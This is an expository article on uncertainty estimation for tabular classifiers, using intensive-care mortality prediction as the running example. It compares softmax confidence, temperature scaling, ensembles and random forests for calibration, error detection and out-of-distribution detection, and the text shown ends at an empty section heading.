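# Bayesian and Ensemble Uncertainty Compared with Softmax Confidence in Tabular Prediction

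## What an uncertainty estimate is asked to do

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning attaches a number to each prediction to indicate how far to trust it. In tabular prediction, the input is one row of a table, such as a patient's measurements or a loan application, and the named columns often mix numbers and categories. A classifier takes the row and returns a probability for each possible class. A neural network computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The highest of these is the softmax confidence. With two classes, many networks instead compute a single logit and use the sigmoid function to turn it into the probability of one class. The confidence is then the larger of that probability and its complement, so a predicted 20 percent risk of death counts as 80 percent confidence in survival.

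A network's softmax output gives a confidence score without extra computation. The main alternatives need more computation because they use several models. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and the spread of those predictions measures how much the models disagree. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble that averages the votes of many decision trees. Bayesian methods build an ensemble by sampling models from a posterior, the probability distribution over a model's parameters after seeing the training data. The reason to use several models is that their disagreement might reveal a lack of knowledge that a single confident probability doesn't show.

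This would matter in intensive care. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether a patient would die in hospital. One of their two data sets was MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and they kept only patients aged 18 or over. *Association Between Serum Osmolality and Acute Kidney Injury in Critically Ill Patients* reports that newborns account for 8,100 of the database's 61,532 intensive-care stays. Suppose someone runs the adult model on one of those newborns. The row has the right columns, so the model returns a risk of death, but nothing in the calculation shows that the training data included no children.

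Or suppose the patient is an adult and a nurse types a lab value with the decimal point one place too far to the right. *Within-Subject Interlaboratory Variability of QuantiFERON-TB Gold In-Tube Tests*, a comparison of tuberculosis blood tests across laboratories, documents a real case in which a misplaced decimal point made a result wrong. In *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, Sowan, Vera and colleagues (2019) describe copying glucose readings by hand into intensive-care records as very common and error-prone. Ulmer and colleagues simulated this kind of error by multiplying one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

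### Three jobs for one number

A doctor reading either prediction would want a warning. People use the number reported with a prediction for three different purposes, and warning about unusual inputs is only one of them.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted 20 percent risk of death will die. Evaluators can't check this for a single patient, so they sort predictions into bins by stated probability and compare the average predicted risk in each bin with the fraction of patients who died. The expected calibration error averages these gaps across bins.

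For error detection, an uncertainty estimate only needs to rank wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, so that a clinician with time to review fifty cases can review those most likely to be wrong. For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it needs to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, whatever the model predicts for them.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats the last two as separate problems and tests softmax confidence on both, using images, text and speech. The results show that confidence can be inaccurate as a probability and still usually rank right answers above wrong ones. On handwritten digits, the network's average confidence was 86 percent for its wrong answers and 91 percent for random noise. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had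 higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97 percent of the time.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between patients. In the MIMIC-III group that Ulmer and colleagues selected, 13.23 percent of stays ended in death. A model that assigned every patient a risk of 13.23 percent would be perfectly calibrated on that group but could not rank patients by risk. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides every logit by the same positive constant. With two classes, this changes every predicted probability except 0.5 but does not change the order of patients by confidence.

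Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found much the same when they compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in a thousand classes. Temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but ranked errors no better than the plain network did. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found most calibration methods useless or harmful for catching misclassified inputs, because the methods narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar damage from popular OOD detection methods. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes Zhu and colleagues' finding and argues that calibration can help in certain tasks with proper techniques.

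Error detection and OOD detection come apart because an input can be familiar and hard, or strange and easy. An adult whose chances really are even belongs to the training distribution, and a good model should be unsure about that patient. A newborn does not belong to it, and the model may still put survival at 0.99, and the newborn may survive. In the ImageNet benchmark the best OOD detector was the Mahalanobis method, which scores how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. It was no use for telling right from wrong predictions on ordinary photographs. (Its win also needs a discount: it had trained on the same type and severity of image corruption that the test used, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level.)

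Good calibration does not ensure OOD detection either. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods on artificial data with two features and known true class probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test set, but none of the four deep-learning methods consistently raised its uncertainty for points far from the training data. A method can be well calibrated despite this failure partly because a calibration score averages over the whole test set, and outliers make up very little of it.

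There is a deeper reason as well, which Grefsrud and colleagues show with a small formula. Suppose *N* observations include *s* cases of class 1, and let α be the strength of a prior assumption that the two classes are equally likely. The estimated probability of class 1 is

$$\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

With α = 0 the estimate is unbiased, or right on average over repeated samples. But after one observation, of class 1, it equals 1 with a variance of zero, which implies complete certainty from a single data point. With α = 1 it equals 2/3, which is far more sensible. This bias toward 0.5 hardly matters where data are plentiful and is desirable where they are scarce. A test that rewards unbiased frequencies on familiar inputs is therefore little help in judging estimates where data are scarce.

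### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The hope that ensembles can do better depends on distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap, and more training data would not remove it. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, give coin flipping as the standard example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce.

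Two patients can have identical rows and different outcomes, and the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on which columns the table has. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty, so a new blood test might separate the two patients. The adult model's uncertainty about newborns is epistemic, because training on newborns would reduce it. The misplaced decimal point fits neither category well, because both definitions concern how well the outcome can be predicted from the row as given, and here the row is wrong.

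The usual way to put numbers on the distinction uses entropy, which for a two-class probability *p* is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy in this form is measured in bits. It is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. For an ensemble of *M* members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\right)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{the difference}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

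Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, called predictive entropy. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, on the reasoning that once a member is fixed, any uncertainty left in its prediction is about the outcome. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is zero when all the members agree and grows as their predictions diverge.

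Take ten members that each predict the risk of death for one patient.

| Predictions of the ten members | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten: 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five: 0.99; five: 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All ten: 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The 0.08 is the entropy of a 0.99 prediction, calculated as 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64. A prediction of 0.01 has the same entropy by symmetry, so the average in the second row is also 0.08. Subtracting that from the total of 1 leaves 0.92.

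A doctor who sees only the averaged probability cannot tell the first two rows apart, because both average 0.5. In the first, every member predicts 0.5. In the second, the members fit the same training data but gave opposite, nearly certain answers, which suggests that the data did not determine the answer for such a patient. The third row is the dangerous one because the epistemic term is zero if the patient is a newborn and all ten members happen to extrapolate in the same direction. Members of the same design are prone to this, and ordinary neural networks in particular can all become more confident as an input moves away from the data.

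On tabular data, separating epistemic from total uncertainty can be useful. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) tested whether ensembles of ten boosted-tree models could rank their own errors and detect strange rows, which had numbers from an unrelated table and categories drawn at random. On the Adult data set, total uncertainty scored 72 at ranking errors and epistemic uncertainty scored 49, on a scale where random ordering gets 0 and perfect ordering 100. Total uncertainty is the better guide to errors because they arise from noise as well as ignorance. But epistemic uncertainty was better at detecting strange rows. It was higher for a strange row than for a familiar one 89% of the time, compared with 52% for total uncertainty, which is barely better than guessing. However, rows assembled from an unrelated table are a cruder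 kind of strangeness than a newborn.

Results on image data are less encouraging. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the aleatoric and epistemic terms on ImageNet for every method they decomposed. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set, but they estimated the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45 for a related decomposition. The formula always returns two numbers, but experiments are needed to show whether they measure different things.

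Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using epistemic uncertainty at all to detect unfamiliar inputs. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior narrows toward a single setting of the parameters, and the sampled models stop disagreeing even on unfamiliar inputs. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian final layer on an image network that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. Out-of-distribution detection got worse as the training set grew.

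The argument is strongest for models simple enough that familiar data determine every parameter. It is less convincing as a point about epistemic uncertainty itself. *JUCAL* defines epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the outcome at a particular input. A million more adult records would reveal little about newborns, so an ideal estimate would stay high for them. In the study by Grefsrud and colleagues, the two methods outside deep learning gave higher uncertainty away from the data, though not always smoothly. The objection is therefore to the approximations that are practical to run, and it is still a serious one.

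### Scoring a detector

The standard measure of OOD detection is the OOD AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of strange inputs that a detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, over all possible thresholds. The area under it has a simpler reading, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, use as their definition:

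$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\big(s(Z)>s(X)\big)$$

Here *s* is the uncertainty score, *Z* is a random OOD input and *X* is a random familiar one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, though many papers multiply these values by 100. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated score can still get 1.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model typically assigns higher confidence to strange inputs than to familiar ones. If a hospital sends its most uncertain predictions to a doctor and lets the others through, an AUROC of 0.3 means that the doctor tends to get ordinary patients' records while corrupted records tend to pass. This is worse than having no detector, because staff will reasonably assume that whatever got through is safe.

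Flipping the sign of the score would not reliably fix the failure, because the failure is inconsistent across datasets. In experiments by Malinin and colleagues, a single boosted-tree model scored 0.29 on one table of customer records, Appetency, and 0.81 on another from the same competition, Churn. Flipping the sign would improve the first result but worsen the second, and nobody knows in advance which of the two a new kind of unusual input will resemble.

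AUROC does not account for how rare strange inputs are. If one patient in a thousand is strange, a threshold that catches 95 percent of strange patients and flags 10 percent of ordinary ones produces about a hundred false alarms for each strange patient it catches. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Some papers therefore also report the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate.

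### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An AUROC for out-of-distribution detection depends on both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution data set, and researchers have used very different kinds of data for the latter.

The simplest choice is corrupted values. Multiplying a column by 1,000 imitates an extreme typing error, but real corruption is often subtler. In the tuberculosis comparison, one laboratory's reader displayed 9.999 for any optical density above its range, and staff treated that figure as a measurement. As a result, six subjects were assigned concentrations of 37.4 to 102.5 units, where the other two laboratories had found 8.6 to 18.4. Eight other subjects received one another's results because rows were misaligned. Checking that column alone is unlikely to reveal such a swap, since the values are real results from other subjects.

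New populations are groups absent from training, like the newborns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) separates fixed criteria, such as age, from those that change during a stay. Its example model predicts readmission or death after discharge from intensive care, and the in-distribution patients are those on their last day there. A patient five days from discharge is out of distribution but may become in-distribution as discharge approaches. The paper adds new diseases, such as COVID-19, as a further group.

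A new data source, such as another hospital, device brand or protocol, changes how people record the data as well as whom the data describe. Ulmer and colleagues tested this with two intensive-care databases, treating each as unfamiliar data for models trained on the other. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that recording procedures change over time, so the data can also shift within one hospital. They also note that most hospital databases contain "test patients", which staff invent to try out new software.

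All of these are forms of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the input features. An unknown class, also called semantic shift, differs because every answer available to the model is wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Much of the image literature tests detectors on unknown classes, but Ulmer and colleagues rejected this approach for mortality prediction, where a third outcome is hard to imagine. The type of shift can also depend on the task. A first COVID-19 case is a covariate shift for a model that predicts death, but an unknown class for one that predicts the diagnosis.

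Rows from new sources and rows from new classes can call for opposite responses. Wu and colleagues want a detector to accept a row from a new person or seller if it belongs to a known class, and to reject a row from a class the model has no label for. They tested TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is a pretrained network that takes a labeled table as input and predicts labels for new rows without retraining. On one table, its median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for the unknown class. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most known-class rows from new sources would also have accepted most rows from the unknown class.

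How far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs lie from the training data also matters. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) call a different data set far-OOD and a held-out subgroup of the same data set near-OOD. On hospital records, they judged far-OOD detection almost solved and near-OOD detection still an open problem. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that no method could detect every kind of OOD input. A claim that a method "detects OOD inputs" therefore means little unless it specifies which inputs.

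### What makes tables different from images

Most of the methods and much of the evidence above come from work on images. Every value in a grayscale image measures the brightness of a pixel. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) stresses that the columns of a table can differ in range and even in type, with continuous measurements beside categories. *Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (2025) adds that the order of rows and columns carries no meaning, so a table has no equivalent of a patch of neighboring pixels that looks wrong.

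Density and distance checks, which score how unusual an input is without using the classifier's confidence, are hard to apply to categorical features. Zadorozhny and colleagues explain that researchers can smooth pixel values into a continuous distribution, but not categories with no natural order. For example, there is no obvious distance between an admission for epilepsy and one for renal failure.

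Missing values are also common, as are the outliers and inaccuracies that *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) lists among the usual defects of tables. A gap can be informative, since doctors order tests according to a patient's condition. But a model needs a number in the cell, and Ulmer and colleagues, like many others, filled gaps with the column's average. An untested patient then looks typical in a check on that column. The researchers did keep the number of measurements as a separate feature, which preserves some of the information.

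Of the differences between images and tables, scale matters most for a misplaced decimal point. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so a corrupted image stays within the same bounds as a clean one. Software usually sets no upper limit on a lab result, and the units of one column are unrelated to those of the next. Rescaling each column to a common spread, as is standard for neural networks, makes ordinary values comparable but does not limit new ones. One typing error can therefore put a row hundreds of standard deviations from every patient in the training set, even when all its other columns are normal.

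## Softmax confidence in a single neural network

A neural network for tabular data computes its logits in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The last layer has no ReLU, so the logits can take any value. For *K* classes with logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, softmax gives class *c* the probability

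$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is the sigmoid of the difference $z=z_1-z_2$:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The exponential makes this probability approach 1 quickly. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, a difference of 5 gives 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995.

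### What training does and does not determine

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the training rows, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Two networks that give the same probabilities on those rows therefore have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from a single lab value *x*, which lies between 0 and 3 for every patient in the training set. Consider three small ReLU networks that share the formula

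$$z=1.5\max(0,x)-w\max(0,x-3)-1$$

and differ only in the weight *w*, which is 0, 1.5 or 3. The term with *w* is zero for every training patient, so all three networks fit the training data equally well. They part company above 3.

| Network | Logit for *x* from 0 to 3 | Logit for *x* above 3 | Risk at *x* = 2 | Risk at *x* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (*w* = 0) | 1.5*x* − 1 | 1.5*x* − 1 | 0.88 | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
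| Flat (*w* = 1.5) | 1.5*x* − 1 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Falling (*w* = 3) | 1.5*x* − 1 | 8 − 1.5*x* | 0.88 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If a nurse types 20 instead of 2, the rising network puts the risk of death within 10⁻¹² of 1, and the falling network puts it almost as close to 0. The training data give no reason to prefer either answer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would favor the rising network because it has the fewest weights to penalize, but this preference for simple functions is not based on data from patients whose lab value is 20.

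None of the three networks flags the mistyped row. The rising network's predictive entropy falls from 0.53 bits for the correct row (*x* = 2) to about 10⁻¹¹ bits for the mistyped one (*x* = 20). The mistyped row also gets higher confidence than any patient in the training range, where confidence never exceeds 0.97. The usual decomposition of uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem either, because its epistemic term measures disagreement among ensemble members and is always zero for a single network.

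### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

The rising network is a simple case of a general result. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that almost any ReLU classifier becomes fully confident when an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. The proof depends on the shape of the function the network computes.

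Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds. Its logits are then an affine function of the row *x*, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$z=Vx+a$$

The matrix *V* has a row for each class and a column for each feature. Its entry $v_{cd}$ is how much the logit of class *c* changes when feature *d* increases by one.

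Changing the pattern of on and off units gives a different *V* and *a*. A network with *N* hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is affine on each. The falling network, for example, has one region below 0, one from 0 to 3 and one above 3. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

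If feature *d* in one patient's row keeps increasing while the other features stay fixed, the row moves along a straight line through the regions. It can't return to a region it has left, because convexity would require all the points in between to belong to that region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the row must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of each class changes at a constant rate. For any two classes *c* and *k*,

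$$\frac{p_c}{p_k}=e^{(v_{cd}-v_{kd})\,x_d+b}$$

where *b* collects everything that doesn't depend on feature *d*. If $v_{cd}$ is larger than the corresponding entry for every other class, this ratio grows exponentially against all of them and the probability of class *c* tends to 1. For a feature that goes toward minus infinity, the class with the smallest entry wins instead.

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens when a whole data row is multiplied by a factor α. If *V* has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every starting data row, some class's probability tends to 1 as α grows. They call the condition on *V* very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless the network's output is constant.

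A typing error usually changes one column and leaves the rest of the row intact. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, therefore adapted the argument to a single feature, with conditions on the matrix *V* of the region where the row ends up:

- **Proposition 1.** If *V* has no zero entries, the gradient of every class probability shrinks to zero as feature *d* grows. Small changes in the input then make almost no difference, and the prediction settles at a fixed value.
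- **Proposition 2.** If, in addition, column *d* of *V* has no duplicate entries, the probability of one class tends to 1.

The extra condition rules out ties. If there are two classes and feature *d* raises both logits at the same rate, the difference between the logits stays the same, so a prediction of 0.6 stays at 0.6 however large the feature becomes. Other features can still change the prediction, so the claim about the gradient in Proposition 1 strictly needs an exception for ties as well.

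The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If feature *d* changes one logit at a rate of 0 and the other at a rate of 1.5, *V* has a zero entry, but the difference between the logits still grows without limit and softmax saturates. Full confidence requires only that a single class has the steepest slope.

Predictive entropy reaches its minimum of zero when one class has all the probability. Ulmer and Cinà's text swaps the maximum and the minimum. They also proved that uncertainty scores computed from several networks converge to fixed values, though these need not be low.

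To illustrate the result, they trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. A single network's confidence was nearly constant across large, open-ended areas that stretched far beyond the data, except in strips along the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. A row that moves parallel to one of the axes eventually leaves such a strip unless the boundary is parallel to that axis.

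These theorems concern limits and don't give a distance at which confidence becomes high, because that depends on the slopes. If a feature changes the difference between two logits by 0.01 per unit, moving it from 2 to 20 changes the difference by only 0.18. The theorems are most relevant to gross errors, such as a value a thousand times too large, and less relevant to a newborn's record, in which many columns may differ moderately from an adult's.

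### Limits of the argument

Ulmer and Cinà's conditions fail mainly when decision boundaries are parallel to an axis. If the predicted risk depends on age but not on a particular lab value, the column of *V* for that lab value contains zeros. In their example with two features, about 6.3 percent of the plotted points had a matrix with at least one zero entry, all of them in one corner of the plot. Even when the conditions fail, the confidence doesn't provide a warning, because a typing error in a column that the network ignores leaves the confidence unchanged.

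The argument does not apply to categorical features. Software usually represents a category, such as the reason for admission, as a set of columns containing only zeros and ones, and these values cannot grow toward infinity. The theorems therefore do not cover a patient with an unfamiliar diagnosis and otherwise ordinary measurements. Ulmer and Cinà leave the categorical case open and suggest that it would need methods that directly compare the training distribution with the new one.

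Hein and colleagues point out that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space, so their theorem suits numerical features such as lab results better than images. A hospital could impose limits by clipping each column to its training range, which in the example would turn 20 into 3. The rising network would then report 0.97 instead of near certainty, but this is still a confident prediction based on a wrong value.

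Networks with other components need separate analysis. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that behaves the same way for very large inputs. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, keeps its internal values within a fixed range, so its logits stay bounded.

Softmax alone doesn't cause the problem. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms of the form

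$$e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

with one term for each training row $x_l$. Far from all the training rows every term is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the *K* classes a probability of about 1/*K*. The same softmax function thus yields maximum uncertainty when the logits fade with distance and near certainty when they grow.

Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with a penalty for confident predictions on generated noise images. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence and penalized that instead. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also reduced it on unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. The method relies on noise covering the space of strange inputs, which is easier when every value lies between 0 and 1. For a patient's record, someone would have to choose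 a noise range for each column, and an erroneous value could fall outside any range they chose.

Growing confidence can also be correct, since an extreme lab value may really mean that a patient is almost certain to die. Grefsrud and colleagues knew the true class probabilities in their artificial data, so they could check how networks extrapolated into the sparse outer part of the distribution. Whether the networks extrapolated correctly depended on the data. On one data set, the deep-learning methods' predictions there matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. On the other, the same methods first underestimated the probability of class 1 and then overestimated it.

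### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction for overconfident networks is temperature scaling. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after finding that large networks were much more confident than accurate. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by making those predictions more confident. In one experiment, on photographs in 100 classes, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent during part of training while the loss on those images rose.

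With *T*, called the temperature, as the constant that divides every logit, the probability of class *c* becomes

$$p_c(T)=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities toward each other, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. The network's weights stay fixed. To choose *T*, the user computes logits for labeled validation rows that the network didn't train on and finds the value that minimizes cross-entropy loss on those rows.

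The method fits only one number, so it needs little data and is hard to overfit. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on the 100-class photographs, and that of a 152-layer network from 5.5 to 1.9 percent on ImageNet. They tested only images and text, not tabular data.

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain that at the best temperature *T*, the average loss on the validation rows equals the loss expected if the model's probabilities were correct. They also prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy of every prediction that isn't already uniform, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits guaranteed to leave the predicted classes unchanged. If the network makes no errors on the validation set, which is more likely when the set is small, the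 best temperature is zero and scaling makes the model completely certain. One safeguard they describe is to keep *T* at 1 or above.

The fitted temperature matches confidence to accuracy on average over the validation rows. Guo and colleagues assume that these rows come from the same distribution as the training and test data. A validation set of ordinary adult patients contains no information about how confident the network should be on a lab value of 20, and the method adjusts every prediction with the same temperature.

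Suppose the best temperature for the rising network in the example is 2. At *x* = 2, the logit falls from 2 to 1, and the predicted risk drops from 0.88 to 0.73. At *x* = 20, the logit falls from 29 to 14.5, but the predicted risk is still 0.9999995. Reducing it to 0.88 would require a temperature of 14.5. At that temperature, every patient in the training range would get a predicted risk between 0.48 and 0.56, which would make the model useless, and a patient at *x* = 200 would still get a predicted risk close to 1.

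If a logit grows without limit as a feature grows, it still does so after being divided by a positive constant. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature rescaling nor an option to reject low-confidence predictions can detect these far inputs. With two classes, temperature rescaling doesn't change the order of rows by confidence, so the OOD AUROC stays exactly the same.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena* that a computer can round the probabilities from different logits to exactly 0 or 1. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, the sigmoid rounds to 1 once the logit passes about 17. The rising network's outputs for lab values of 20 and 200 would then be identical, and the stored probability would not show which value was further from the data.

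### The case for softmax confidence

Besides requiring no extra computation, softmax confidence is a natural score for detecting errors. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, one minus its confidence would be the chance that its prediction was wrong, and no other score computed from the same row could rank its errors better.

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the highest softmax probability a standard baseline for more complicated methods to beat. Its score for ranking right answers above wrong ones fell from 97 percent on handwritten digits to 93 percent on photographs in ten classes and 87 percent on those in 100 classes. For a simple classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive, the score was 82 percent. The ranking was generally worse on tasks where the classifier made more errors, which matters for tables because many tabular outcomes are hard to predict.

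The baseline also detected many unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to recognize ten classes of objects had an AUROC of 0.95 when tested on photographs of scenes. The digit network's average confidence on random noise was 91 percent, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because its confidence on real digits was usually higher. The weakest result came from a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text. On blog posts, its AUROC was 0.61 and its average confidence was 93 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that these posts were unusually close to the training distribution. None of these tests included an input value that could grow without limit, as a mistyped lab result can.

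Recent measurements on tabular data mostly concern calibration. Berta and colleagues tested correction methods on about 1,750 combinations of model and tabular data set, and on a smaller number of image tasks. On a recent collection of two-class tabular tasks, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error by an average of 0.63 percentage points (margin of error 0.60). On two-class image tasks, it lowered the error by 2.24 points (margin of error 1.84). Temperature scaling thus had less miscalibration to correct on the tables, although the image average comes from just 13 experiments. The tabular average also combines results from eight pretrained foundation models with results from three kinds of network trained on each table, so it doesn't describe ordinary networks alone.

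Ordinary networks do much worse in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), which compares 21 classifiers on two-class tasks from the same collection, TabArena. Before any correction, the plain multilayer perceptron, the standard network described above, was among the three worst by cross-entropy loss. It tended to do worse than a model that ignores the row and always predicts the overall class frequencies. A network can score this badly and still rank patients usefully, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. A wrong prediction has a loss of 4.6 at 99 percent confidence, compared with 0.9 at 60 percent.

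The two studies are compatible, since Berta and colleagues selected only highly competitive models and used tuned settings. Calibration on familiar tabular data therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and how well it is tuned.

Correcting the probabilities after training doesn't always improve them. Manokhin and Grønhaug didn't test temperature scaling, but they tested Platt scaling, which rescales the logit in the same way and also adds a constant. Across all models, it reduced the loss in 49.8 percent of cases. Some of the damage may come from the smaller training set, because they had to hold back rows to fit the correction.

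A plain neural network most needs a reliable confidence score on noisy rows. In *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025) ranked test rows by estimated aleatoric uncertainty and compared a plain network with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, at predicting numerical outcomes. On four data sets, the network trailed XGBoost by significantly more on the noisiest rows.

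They also created noise deliberately by removing informative columns. They treated small photographs as rows of a table and kept only 50 of the 3,072 values in each. With all the values, a plain network classified 58.3 percent of the pictures correctly, and a version with learned representations of the numerical columns classified 57.2 percent correctly. With 50 values the order reversed, with the plain network at 47.5 percent and the other version at 48.7 percent.

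A single softmax output can represent uncertainty due to noise, since a network can learn to predict probabilities near 0.5 for patients whose outcomes really vary. It is less clear whether plain tabular networks do this well enough to rank their own errors. Kartashev and colleagues measured prediction error and accuracy, and the two calibration studies evaluated probabilities but did not test whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Most of the direct evidence that softmax confidence can detect errors still comes from images and text.

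## Random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts rows by comparing one column at a time with a threshold, such as whether a lab value is above 2.5. Each comparison, called a split, leads to one of two branches, and every path ends in a leaf. A leaf contains the training rows that followed the same path, and their outcomes determine the prediction for any new row that lands there. A mistyped lab value affects a tree differently from a ReLU network because a tree has no logit that can grow without limit.

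The simplest prediction for a class is its share of the rows in the leaf, but in a small leaf this is too extreme. Shaker and Hüllermeier use the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary row of each class, just as Grefsrud and colleagues' formula does with α = 1. If a leaf holds *n* training rows, $n_y$ of them in class *y*, and there are *K* classes, the tree's probability is

$$p(y)=\frac{n_y+1}{n+K}$$

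Three survivors and no deaths then give a risk of death of 1/5, or 0.2. Eight survivors give 0.1, and eight deaths give 0.9.

A random forest consists of many trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample (a random draw of training rows with replacement). The training algorithm also chooses each split from a random subset of the columns. The forest's predicted probability is the average of its trees' predictions. Because the trees are trained on different samples, a forest is already an ensemble, and measuring the disagreement among its trees requires no extra models.

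Tree depth can change the uncertainty estimates a great deal. If the trees keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class, and the software applies no Laplace correction, every tree gives a probability of 0 or 1 and has zero entropy. The usual decomposition then attributes all uncertainty to disagreement between trees and none to noise (the aleatoric term), even for patients whose true probability is 1/2. With the correction and only one row per leaf, every tree gives 1/3 or 2/3, so the aleatoric term is 0.92 bits for every patient, regardless of how noisy the patient's outcome is.

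*Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) warns that tuning matters for a forest's probabilities, which is easy to overlook because the settings barely affect its error rate. Shaker and Hüllermeier limited their trees to ten levels and left the effect of such settings on uncertainty for later study.

### Disagreement and relative likelihood

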